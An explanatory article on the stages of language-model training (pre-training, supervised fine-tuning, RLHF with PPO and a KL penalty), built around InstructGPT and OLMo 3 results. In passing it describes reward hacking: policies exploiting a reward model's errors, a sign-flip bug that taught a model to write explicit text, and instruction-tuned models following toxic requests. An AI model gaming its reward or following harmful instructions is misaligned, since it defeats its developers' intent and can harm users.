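# Pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF: what each stage does and which can be skipped

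## What are the three stages, and when is a base model prompt-capable?

Most chat assistants run on large language models trained in three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The recipe took its familiar form at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They started from GPT-3, which had only been pre-trained, put it through the other two stages and called the result InstructGPT.

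The two later stages take human labour and considerable engineering, and developers have asked whether a model needs them. Some have asked the same about pre-training. Whether the later stages can be skipped depends largely on how well the model already behaves after pre-training when given a suitable prompt.

### Tokens, prediction and base models

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average for English at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. Different models may split the same sentence differently, and "red" with a space before it may be a different token from "red" without one.

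Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. To generate text, a program picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the run and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in view of the tokens before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

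Because each pick is random, the same request can lead to a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next.

Pre-training starts with random weights, the numbers in the network that determine its probabilities, and adjusts them until the model predicts real text well. A model with no other training is called a base model. It only continues text, and the most likely continuation of a question is not always an answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. This is a reasonable prediction because quizzes and worksheets contain many such lists. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) makes the same point about bare instructions in general: it is understandable that a model trained only on internet text handles them badly.

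A base model may have the relevant knowledge even when it doesn't answer a question. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and a calendar note for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with post-training (all training after pre-training), named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

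In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) call the underlying problem an objective mismatch. Training rewards a good fit to the statistics of text, while the user wants something done. For many requests, such as a request for a funny reply, nobody can write down the user's objective in a form that a model could be trained on directly. SFT works around this by using examples, and RLHF by using comparisons.

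### One request through the three stages

If a user asks the base model GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well begin writing phrases similar to the request, Fortune (2022) reported. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, said the output might turn to gravity, relativity or the Big Bang. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), he said the model guesses at a pattern as if the request were text on a random web page.

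For SFT, people write good answers to requests of this sort. A contractor might write three short sentences about a rocket, two astronauts and a walk on the Moon. Training then continues much as before, with next-token prediction, but on text in which an answer always follows a request. Developers also put every example into a fixed layout, the chat template, which marks whether each passage comes from the user or the assistant and where it ends. After enough examples, the model answers a request and then produces the end marker, even if nobody wrote an answer for that request.

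RLHF starts from answers the model has written. People compare them and mark the ones they prefer. For example, one answer about the moon landing may be correct but full of words like "trajectory", while another may be plain and short. From many such judgements, a second model, called the reward model, learns to score answers by predicting how much people would like them. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of the high-scoring ones. According to Axios, InstructGPT, which was trained this way, explained the moon landing by saying that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back so that everyone could see them.

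Chaudhari and colleagues describe SFT as imitation. The model learns to copy good summaries, for example, without being told what makes them good. RLHF is an attempt to infer the standard behind people's judgements and train the model on it. According to Lambert, SFT adjusts the model token by token towards one particular text, whereas RLHF works on whole answers and also pushes the model away from bad ones.

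The literature often uses two terms from reinforcement learning, "policy" and "reward". A policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and the action is the next token, so the policy is the language model being trained. The reward is the number that training tries to increase. In RLHF, it is usually a single score for a complete answer. A reward model only approximates human judgement, so the policy can drift towards text that scores well but reads badly. To limit this, developers usually reduce the reward by a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model, usually the policy as it was at the start of RLHF.

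Current pipelines have more than three parts. Many developers add mid-training, a late phase of next-token training on selected data such as mathematics, code and instructions. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a bridge between pre-training and post-training. Many also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer against a known solution or a test, so no reward model is needed. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented recipe, has eight post-training stages. Post-training has also grown, and now processes about as much data as GPT-3's entire pre-training did, according to *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026). SFT's place in the pipeline has changed least. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats SFT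 as the relatively standardised core of post-training, with many design choices around it still open.

### Prompting

A prompt is the text that a model receives and continues. A well-chosen prompt can make a helpful answer the most likely continuation without changing the model's weights.

The simplest method is to put the request in a template with an instruction. For the moon-landing request, the prompt might start with a line saying that clear answers to children's questions follow, then give the request, and end with "Answer:". *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) uses a similar fixed template as its baseline for getting answers from base models. A longer prompt adds a few example requests with their answers before the new request. The model picks up the pattern from the prompt, an ability researchers call in-context learning. The examples can be the same for every user, or a search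 program can find the ones most similar to the new request. *In-Context Alignment* retrieves nine on average.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic prompted a model with fourteen conversations that two of them had made up, 4,600 words in all, between a human and an assistant who is always polite, helpful and accurate. The user's request is added as the human's next line, and the model writes the assistant's reply. The model is still continuing a transcript, but one in which the assistant explains things well.

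Training on the same conversations, rather than supplying them as context in a prompt, would change the probabilities the model gives to text in general. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt gives a very high probability to 64 as the next item. A model fine-tuned on the list does not give 64 a high probability at the start of a new text, because the training has only made it treat such lists as more common.

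A long prompt takes up part of the context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can work with at a time, and the computer normally has to process it again for every request. Askell and colleagues also suspect that there is a limit to what prompts can achieve, since a prompted model may only blend and imitate its training text. They give an example involving honesty, in which a humble and helpful assistant in a transcript might imply that it can book a flight, and a base model can repeat that claim even though it can't book anything.

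### Three tests of a base model

A base model is prompt-capable if, given a suitable prompt and no further training, it gives usable assistant-style answers often enough for people or programs to judge them and improve on them. This is a matter of degree and depends on the prompt and the task, so a model may be prompt-capable for short explanations but not for long proofs. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) cautions that earlier work on prompting in place of fine-tuning covered only a few base models. "Usable" covers three properties that need separate tests.

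One requirement is format. The model has to reply as the assistant, keep to the request and stop. Stopping is hard for a model trained to continue text, because a transcript normally goes on with the human's next line after the assistant's reply. Askell and colleagues made use of this by treating the label "Human:" as the signal that a reply had ended. They left unprompted base models out of their comparisons because they thought such models would be very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or produce the signal.

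Some of the sampled answers must also be good, and how many depends on the purpose. A company offering a prompted base model to customers needs nearly all of them to be good. A model used as a starting point for reinforcement learning can be much worse, because training can make a good answer more frequent once it appears. If one moon-landing explanation in ten is clear and correct, a person comparing ten of them can pick it out. If the model never produces one, the person can only choose among bad answers, and training will reinforce the least bad. Researchers use the term coverage for the probability that a model gives to good answers before any training to prefer them, and developers can estimate it by sampling.

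The remaining test is how the model responds to harmful requests. Askell and colleagues want an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Being harmless includes politely refusing to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb and, ideally, recognising such requests when they are disguised. Next-token prediction does not inherently favour a refusal over other continuations. The prompt may not favour one much either, because its fourteen conversations contain no refusals. Any refusal therefore has to follow from the general character of the assistant they portray.

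A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. It may keep to the format but give a false account of the moon landing, or explain the landing well and then invent the child's next question. It may do well on both format and quality and still explain how to make a bomb. A weak model may look safe only because it cannot give a coherent answer to a dangerous question. A claim that some base model "already behaves like an assistant" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which property was measured.

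### Four meanings of "skipping a stage"

"We skipped SFT" can describe four quite different decisions.

The simplest way to skip a stage is to omit it, so that nobody does its work at any point, in any form. A developer omits SFT by starting reinforcement learning on a base model that was never trained on example answers, and omits RLHF by releasing a model straight after SFT, with no training on preferences.

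Replacing a stage means using a less demanding method to do its job. SFT can be replaced by a prompt or by context distillation, which Askell and colleagues introduced. Context distillation trains the model to behave without the prompt as it did with it, which frees the context window and requires no answers beyond those in the prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces the separate reward model and reinforcement learning of RLHF with training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This saves engineering and computation, but the developer still needs the preference judgements.

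Some of the work of SFT can also happen during pre-training. Arcee AI, a developer of openly available models, released several versions of its Trinity Large model from a single training run. "TrueBase" was taken 10 trillion tokens into pre-training and had seen no instruction data. "Base" was taken at the end of the full 17-trillion-token run, which, according to Arcee AI, includes mid-training. The first announcement described TrueBase as "what many would consider a true base model", which suggests that ordinary base models often include more than plain pre-training. A model that saw instructions and answers late in pre-training may hold the assistant format with very little prompting. A developer who then skips SFT has already done part of its work.

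Finally, a developer can reuse a model on which someone else has already run the stage. Lambert recounts that Alpaca and Vicuna, two early open chat models, were made by fine-tuning Meta's base model, the original LLaMA. Their developers did no pre-training, but the models depended on Meta's. Similarly, a team that applies reinforcement learning "without SFT" to another company's finished chat model relies on the SFT that company already did. Reuse is often sensible for a small team, but it doesn't show that a model can do without the stage.

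The right choice in any of these decisions can differ for usefulness and for safety. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes fine-tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were difficult to draw out with prompts alone. If so, a better prompt, or a base model that responds more readily to prompts, could replace much of the fine-tuning needed to make a model useful. The same post warns that a model trained to follow instructions may become easier to misuse, because it will also follow harmful instructions unless it learns to refuse them. A shortcut may preserve the model's clear explanation of the moon landing but lose its refusal of harmful requests, and a developer who tests only harmless requests will not notice.

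## How does the full pipeline work, step by step?

Later shortcuts are usually compared with InstructGPT because OpenAI published the amount of data, the loss functions and most of the settings for each step. Ouyang and colleagues trained it in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), each starting from a GPT-3 model of the same size. OpenAI had already tried the method on narrower tasks. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used human comparisons to train GPT-2, a smaller predecessor of GPT-3, to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise articles.

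InstructGPT's RLHF stage has two steps: training the reward model on contractors' rankings, and then the reinforcement learning itself.

### The people and the prompts

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. A screening test measured how well applicants recognised sensitive content and how closely their rankings matched the researchers'.

Most of the prompts for the later steps came from customers trying out an earlier, SFT-only version of InstructGPT on OpenAI's Playground, a web page for testing models. To train the first version, contractors had to write the prompts themselves, because users of plain GPT-3 seldom submitted anything that looked like an instruction. OpenAI therefore needed a model with some SFT before it could collect many instructions from customers.

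| Step | Training prompts from contractors | Training prompts from customers | Total | Human work for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | One written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | None |

The SFT figure overstates how varied the tasks were, because contractors often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers turned it into several training prompts by choosing different examples each time. The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for the contractors' own prompts and 88 for the customers'. About 96% of the data was in English. In the reward-model data, 46% of customers' prompts were requests for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions and 11% were requests for ideas.

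OpenAI told the contractors who labelled the training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, so the reward model learned from judgements that put helpfulness first. For the final evaluations, OpenAI reversed that order.

### One loss for pre-training and SFT

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. In pre-training, the loss for a text is

L_pre = − Σ_t log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

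where x_t is the token at position t and the logarithm is the natural one. A token adds little to the loss if the model gave it a high probability and a lot if the model gave it a low one. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the lowest loss goes with the highest probability for the whole text.

SFT keeps this loss but applies it to answers. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) writes it, for a prompt x and a demonstration y, as

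L_SFT = − Σ_i log π(y_i | x, y₁, …, y_{i−1})

averaged over the dataset, where π is the language model. The sum covers only the tokens of the answer, and the prompt serves as context. For the moon-landing request, training raises the probability of the contractor's first word given the request, then of the second word given the request and the first word, and so on to the end marker. Each token has the same weight, whether it carries the central fact or is a comma.

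Ouyang and colleagues found that this loss is a poor guide to when to stop SFT. On demonstrations held back from training, it began to worsen after one pass through the data, but human ratings and reward-model scores improved with more passes. The researchers therefore trained for 16 passes and chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score.

### From rankings to a reward

Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. OpenAI therefore got an average of about ten comparisons from each of the 33,207 prompts.

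The reward model is a language model with a new last layer. Where the old layer gave a probability for every token in the vocabulary, the new one gives a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt and a complete answer. A standard formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, connects these numbers to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a plain account of the moon landing has a reward of 1.2 and an account full of words like "trajectory" has a reward of 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts people will choose the plain account about 73% of the time.

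For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice:

L_RM = − log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

If the contractor picks the plain account, the loss is 0.31 and training pushes the two scores further apart. If the contractor picks the other one, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores towards each other, almost three times as hard. OpenAI processed all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged the loss over them. When the researchers instead shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because each answer appeared in several pairs.

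Only differences between rewards affect the predictions, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. OpenAI fixed the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The judgements were noisy, and two contractors agreed on only about 73% of comparisons.

### The reinforcement-learning objective

In the last step, the policy writes answers and training tries to maximise

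E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

The first E is an average over prompts and the answers that the policy π writes for them. The second is an average over passages z of pre-training text. In InstructGPT, the reference model π_ref is the SFT model with its weights frozen. The number β sets the weight of the penalty, and γ sets the weight of the pre-training text.

The logarithm compares how likely an answer is under the policy and under the reference model. Averaged over the policy's answers, it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the KL penalty its name. If an answer has a reward of 2.0 and a log-probability ratio of 5, a β of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.5 and a net reward of 1.5. A log ratio of 5 means that the policy is 148 times as likely as the reference model to write this exact answer. In a 50-token answer, making each token just 10.5% more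 likely is enough to produce that difference. OpenAI set β at 0.02, which would reduce the penalty in this example to 0.1.

Without the penalty, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), and its text loses coherence (*Back to Basics*, 2024). Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of values for β. People rated the answers poorly at both 0 and 2, and the best results came at around 0.01 to 0.02.

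The KL penalty can keep a model's text fluent, but it won't correct a reward that favours the wrong content. Ziegler and colleagues describe a coding error at OpenAI that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training still favoured natural language. The contractors had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned overnight to write nothing else, in fluent English.

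Ouyang and colleagues call the method PPO without the γ term and PPO-ptx with it, and "InstructGPT" normally means PPO-ptx. They added the term because plain PPO made the model worse at several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss called an alignment tax. For every answer in reinforcement learning, PPO-ptx also trains on eight passages of pre-training text, with γ set to 27.8. When the researchers instead strengthened the KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising β to 100 times its usual value, the lost abilities still did not fully return and the reward dropped sharply.

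### How PPO changes the policy

Each token is a discrete choice, so an answer's score cannot be differentiated directly with respect to the policy's weights. OpenAI got round this by using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general-purpose reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Each round begins with 512 prompts. The policy generates an answer to each one, and the reward model scores the complete answers. The KL penalty applies to each token, but the score is added only at the last one. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) plots the per-token rewards for one answer, in which the last token gets the reward model's score of 4.5 and all the other values are small penalties.

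A single score at the end doesn't show which tokens contributed to it. PPO therefore trains another network, the value model, to estimate after every token how much reward is still to come. If the estimate is 0.8 after the first sentence about the moon landing and a well-chosen phrase raises it to 1.1, the phrase was about 0.3 better than expected, a difference called the advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

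Since the advantages are only estimates from a limited sample, a large step could ruin the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) uses clipping to remove the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set range in one round. InstructGPT set this range to 0.2, so a token that starts the round with a probability of 0.10 gains nothing further from going above 0.12. Clipping applies only to change since the start of the round, so the policy can still move far over many rounds. The KL penalty discourages this by penalizing the policy's distance from a fixed model.

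InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 256,000 answers over 500 rounds, or about eight answers per prompt. It involved four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. Even for the 175-billion-parameter policy, OpenAI kept the reward and value models at 6 billion parameters, because larger ones needed more computation and trained less stably. The whole step took little computation compared with pre-training. For the largest model, Ouyang and colleagues report 3,640 petaflop/s-days for pre-training GPT-3, 4.9 for SFT and 60 for PPO-ptx, where one unit is a day's work at a million billion operations per second. A developer who skips SFT therefore avoids having contractors write example answers, but saves hardly any computation.

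### The best policy the objective allows

Leaving aside the pre-training term, it is possible to work out exactly which policy would maximise the reward minus the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues used the result in 2019, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a full derivation, which they then use to build DPO. For a given prompt x, the best policy is

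π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why this is the maximum, take logarithms of both sides and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Put this expression in place of r(x, y) in the objective. The reference model cancels out, and for any policy π the objective becomes

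β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second part is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) compares the formula to Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the weight of the evidence. The same formula applies whether the rewards come from people or an automatic check.

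For a developer thinking of skipping SFT, the important factor is π_ref(y|x). Suppose the base model is both the starting point and the reference, and it gives an assistant-style answer to a certain request with probability 0.01. The other 0.99 goes to lists of further questions, stray web text and so on. Suppose also that assistant-style answers score 1 point more than everything else, and that β is 0.2. The exponential factor then multiplies their weight, relative to everything else, by exp(1/0.2) = exp(5), or about 148. This gives them a weight of 0.01 × 148 = 1.48 against 0.99 for the rest, so at the optimum their probability rises from 0.01 to 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.99), or about 0.60.

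| Probability under the reference model | At the optimum, β = 0.2 | At the optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | more than 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | more than 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.015 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A prompt that raises the probability of assistant-style answers from 0.01% to 1% thus raises their probability at the optimum from 1.5% to 60% when β = 0.2. SFT also makes these answers more likely, and does so more thoroughly by changing the weights.

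If the reference model gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, no reward can raise it, because the formula multiplies by that probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how, as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers among those that the reference model supports. A standard language model gives every token some probability, however small, so exact zeros come only from rounding or from sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens. For any answer above zero, a modest increase in reward can offset a much lower probability. At β = 0.2, an answer that is a hundred times rarer under the reference model needs only 0.92 more reward to become as likely as the more common one.

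Training can also amplify the reward model's mistakes. Suppose a nonsense response has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model, but the reward model wrongly scores it 3 points above everything else. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy produces that response 77% of the time. β is hard to choose when the reference is a base model, because a strong penalty keeps the policy close to a model that answers questions with more questions, while a weak one lets it move to text on which nobody has checked the reward model.

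### What training can find by sampling

The formula describes where training would end up if it could account for every possible answer. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a 1-point advantage in reward multiplies an answer's relative weight by exp(50), about 5 followed by 21 zeros. An answer with that advantage over every other answer would end up with practically all of the probability, even if it started at one in a billion. But PPO learns only from answers sampled from the policy, and in practice this one would almost certainly never be sampled.

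InstructGPT's run used 256,000 samples. If assistant-style answers had a probability of 0.01 on every prompt, the run would produce about 2,560 of them, which is plenty to learn from. At a probability of one in a million, the expected number would be about 0.26, with a 77% chance of seeing none. This calculation is too pessimistic because it keeps the probabilities fixed during training. All prompts share the same weights, so what the model learns from one prompt carries over to others, and a slightly better answer can be a step towards a much better one. But training can only start if the sampled answers differ in reward, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce.

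Ziegler and colleagues measured how far training fell short of the optimum in a case where they knew the true reward. They used a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to write 24-token continuations of passages from books. In place of people, a classifier trained on Amazon reviews scored how positive the text was. They estimated the best possible policy by sampling many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training samples, PPO was still well short of this estimate, though much longer training closed most of the gap. Estimating the optimum was impractical for policies far from the starting model, because the samples needed were too rare.

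That run was about eight times as long as InstructGPT's, on a far simpler task. It is one experiment with a small model, so the size of the gap may differ in larger models. Still, it is a good reason not to treat the 0.60 in the example as a forecast. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* also notes that practical algorithms, including PPO and the later GRPO, optimize objectives that only approximate the one behind the formula.

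### What the SFT model supplies to the later steps

In the standard RLHF recipe, the SFT model provides the reward model's starting weights, the reference model, most of the answers that people compare, and the starting policy. A developer who skips SFT has to get each of these elsewhere, and some are much easier to replace than others.

The starting weights of the reward model are probably the easiest to change. Ouyang and colleagues describe their reward model as an SFT model with a new last layer, but they report in an appendix that the final version started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets. They got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from an SFT model. The value model starts from the reward model's weights. Lambert lists alternatives, including an SFT model with a new last layer and an entirely new network, which takes longer to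 train.

The reference model can be any fixed language model whose text the policy should stay close to. *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses the SFT model as the reference in its first round of reinforcement learning and the model produced by that round in its second. Ouyang and colleagues also tried GPT-3 as the reference when they tested whether a stronger penalty would restore lost abilities, and got similar results. Their policy had still been through SFT, so the test doesn't show what happens when a base model is both the reference and the starting point.

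The answers that people compare are harder to replace. OpenAI's contractors mostly ranked answers from SFT models, along with some from policies already in reinforcement learning. A reward model trained on these rankings learns mostly from text that at least attempts the task. If the answers come from a base model, many of the comparisons may be between two failures, and the reward model learns little about what separates a good answer from a passable one. To get more useful comparisons, a developer can prompt the base model, use answers from another model or collect new comparisons as the policy improves. Ziegler and colleagues took the last approach for summarisation, but found it slow to debug and hard to combine with quality control.

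The starting policy determines which answers are sampled during RL training. OpenAI trained a separate model for this purpose instead of using its ordinary SFT model. It made only two passes over the demonstrations and mixed in 10% pre-training text, although the final result did not seem very sensitive to these choices. A base model used as the starting policy needs a prompt or enough coverage to produce some good answers, and it also has to end them. Lambert describes a common failure in which answers reach the length limit and the reward model scores the cut-off text unpredictably. His remedy is to score only answers that reach the end marker and give overlong ones a fixed penalty. Ziegler and colleagues used a similar rule for summaries, giving a score of −1 to any without a line break at about the right length.

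Their main summarisation runs used no SFT. Pre-trained GPT-2 was the starting policy, the reference model and the starting point for the reward model, and it generated the first summaries for people to compare. To prompt for summaries without demonstrations, the researchers added "TL;DR:" to the end of each article, because that phrase often precedes summaries in GPT-2's web training data.

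## What does each stage add?

Researchers can measure what a stage adds by comparing the models just before and just after it on the same prompts. Ouyang and colleagues did this for InstructGPT, using prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Contractors compared each version's answers with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which the researchers chose as the baseline because its performance was near the middle of the range.

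### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

Contractors ranked plain GPT-3's answers last. A few-shot prompt, with several worked examples before the request, improved them considerably. SFT did better than the prompt, and reinforcement learning did better than SFT. PPO did about as well as PPO-ptx, which mixes pre-training text into the reinforcement learning stage. The later stages also made up for a large difference in size, since contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

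| 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT compared with | Share of comparisons InstructGPT won |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on OpenAI's demonstrations | 73% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on T0 | 79% |

These win rates show only roughly how far apart the models are. InstructGPT beat the SFT model about as often as it beat prompted GPT-3, even though the SFT model ranked higher than prompted GPT-3. The margins of error, 2 to 4 percentage points, are wide enough to explain this mismatch.

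To find the prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour with GPT-3 and submitted their two best attempts. The winner was the one whose answers got the highest reward-model score. A couple of hours of prompt-writing closed a good part of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, but far from all of it.

FLAN and T0 are public collections of language tasks, such as classification and question answering, with instructions attached. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. The resulting models performed about as well as prompted GPT-3 and worse than the model trained on OpenAI's own demonstrations, which covered fewer than 13,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues point out that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests. So what SFT adds depends heavily on whether its examples resemble the requests the model will get.

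Customers had written the test prompts for earlier versions of InstructGPT, so the prompts may have favoured it. OpenAI repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to plain GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly. Contractors who had produced none of the training data also ranked the models in much the same way.

InstructGPT also made up fewer facts. In tasks such as summarisation, where an answer should use only information from the source text, it invented information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often, though the smallest PPO-ptx model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. Both comparisons measure the combined effect of SFT and reinforcement learning, so they don't show which stage caused the improvement.

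Toxicity does differ between the stages, but RLHF performs less well here. When the prompt asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, which supports OpenAI's warning that a model trained to follow instructions may be easier to misuse. Human raters found the SFT model the least toxic, but they also liked its answers least and thought they followed on least well from the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it may have written very short or degenerate text. On two tests of social bias, InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3.

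### The alignment tax

Plain PPO had an alignment tax, meaning lower scores than GPT-3, on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage; and on French-to-English translation. PPO-ptx reduced all these losses and scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it still scored lower on DROP, the second version of SQuAD and translation. Contractors liked PPO and PPO-ptx about equally.

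Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that RLHF's effect on accuracy depended on model size. In small models, average accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and text completion fell sharply after RLHF. In models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, it rose when the test gave only the question and stayed the same when the test also gave worked examples. TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, was the only test on which the larger models did not improve. Bai and colleagues warn that alignment research confined to small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

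RLHF improved scores on bare questions but added nothing when the prompt included worked examples, which show a base model what kind of answer is expected. The gain on bare questions may therefore come mostly from a better grasp of what is being asked, with little new knowledge. Anthropic's coding results fit this reading. RLHF on ordinary conversation improved the programming scores of models already fine-tuned on code, and Bai and colleagues presume the cause was better general instruction-following.

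Size alone may not determine whether a model has an alignment tax. OpenAI and Anthropic used different preference data and mostly different tests, and Anthropic got its gains without mixing in pre-training text. Anthropic also used context distillation instead of SFT on written demonstrations. The tax varies with the model, the data and the test, so developers have to measure it each time.

### OLMo 3, stage by stage

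By 2025 training had more stages, and developers often reported scores after each one. The fullest open record comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and intermediate versions of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The base models went through three stages: pre-training on 5.5 to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-training on selected data, and further training to handle longer texts.

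| Score after | Maths, 7B | Code, 7B | Maths, 32B | Code, 32B | Non-science multiple choice, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 23.5 | 19.8 | 48.4 | 29.8 | 80.6 |
| Mid-training | 59.8 | 31.9 | 69.7 | 39.7 | 85.7 |
| Long-context extension | 54.4 | 30.6 | 61.4 | 39.7 | 85.6 |

Mid-training used 100 billion tokens for the 7B model, less than 2% of the pre-training total, yet it more than doubled the maths score. For the 32B model, the team did two such runs and averaged their weights. The long-context stage then lowered maths scores by 5 to 8 points. The team kept that stage because it raised the length of text the model can handle from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens, an improvement the maths tests don't measure.

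The mid-training data included some instructions with answers and worked-out chains of reasoning, which are the usual material of SFT. When the team removed this data in a separate experiment and kept the total number of tokens the same, the average score fell from 50.7 to 48.8 and the maths score from 48.7 to 43.1. These are tests for base models, so an OLMo 3 base model already has some of the benefit of SFT before post-training begins.

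Chat formatting did have to wait until SFT. When the mid-training data included the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, the base model began to write those tokens in its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 49 to 0. Most of the fall occurred because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. Formatting the chats in ordinary text caused only a small drop, to 46. The team removed all chat formatting from mid-training.

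Post-training produced several models, including OLMo 3 Think, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Most of the reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards, but some used general chat prompts whose answers no program can check. The team first stopped reinforcement learning at 750 steps, then later continued to 2,300 and released the result as OLMo 3.1 Think.

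| OLMo Think, 32B | After SFT | After DPO | After RL, 750 steps | After RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition maths) | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
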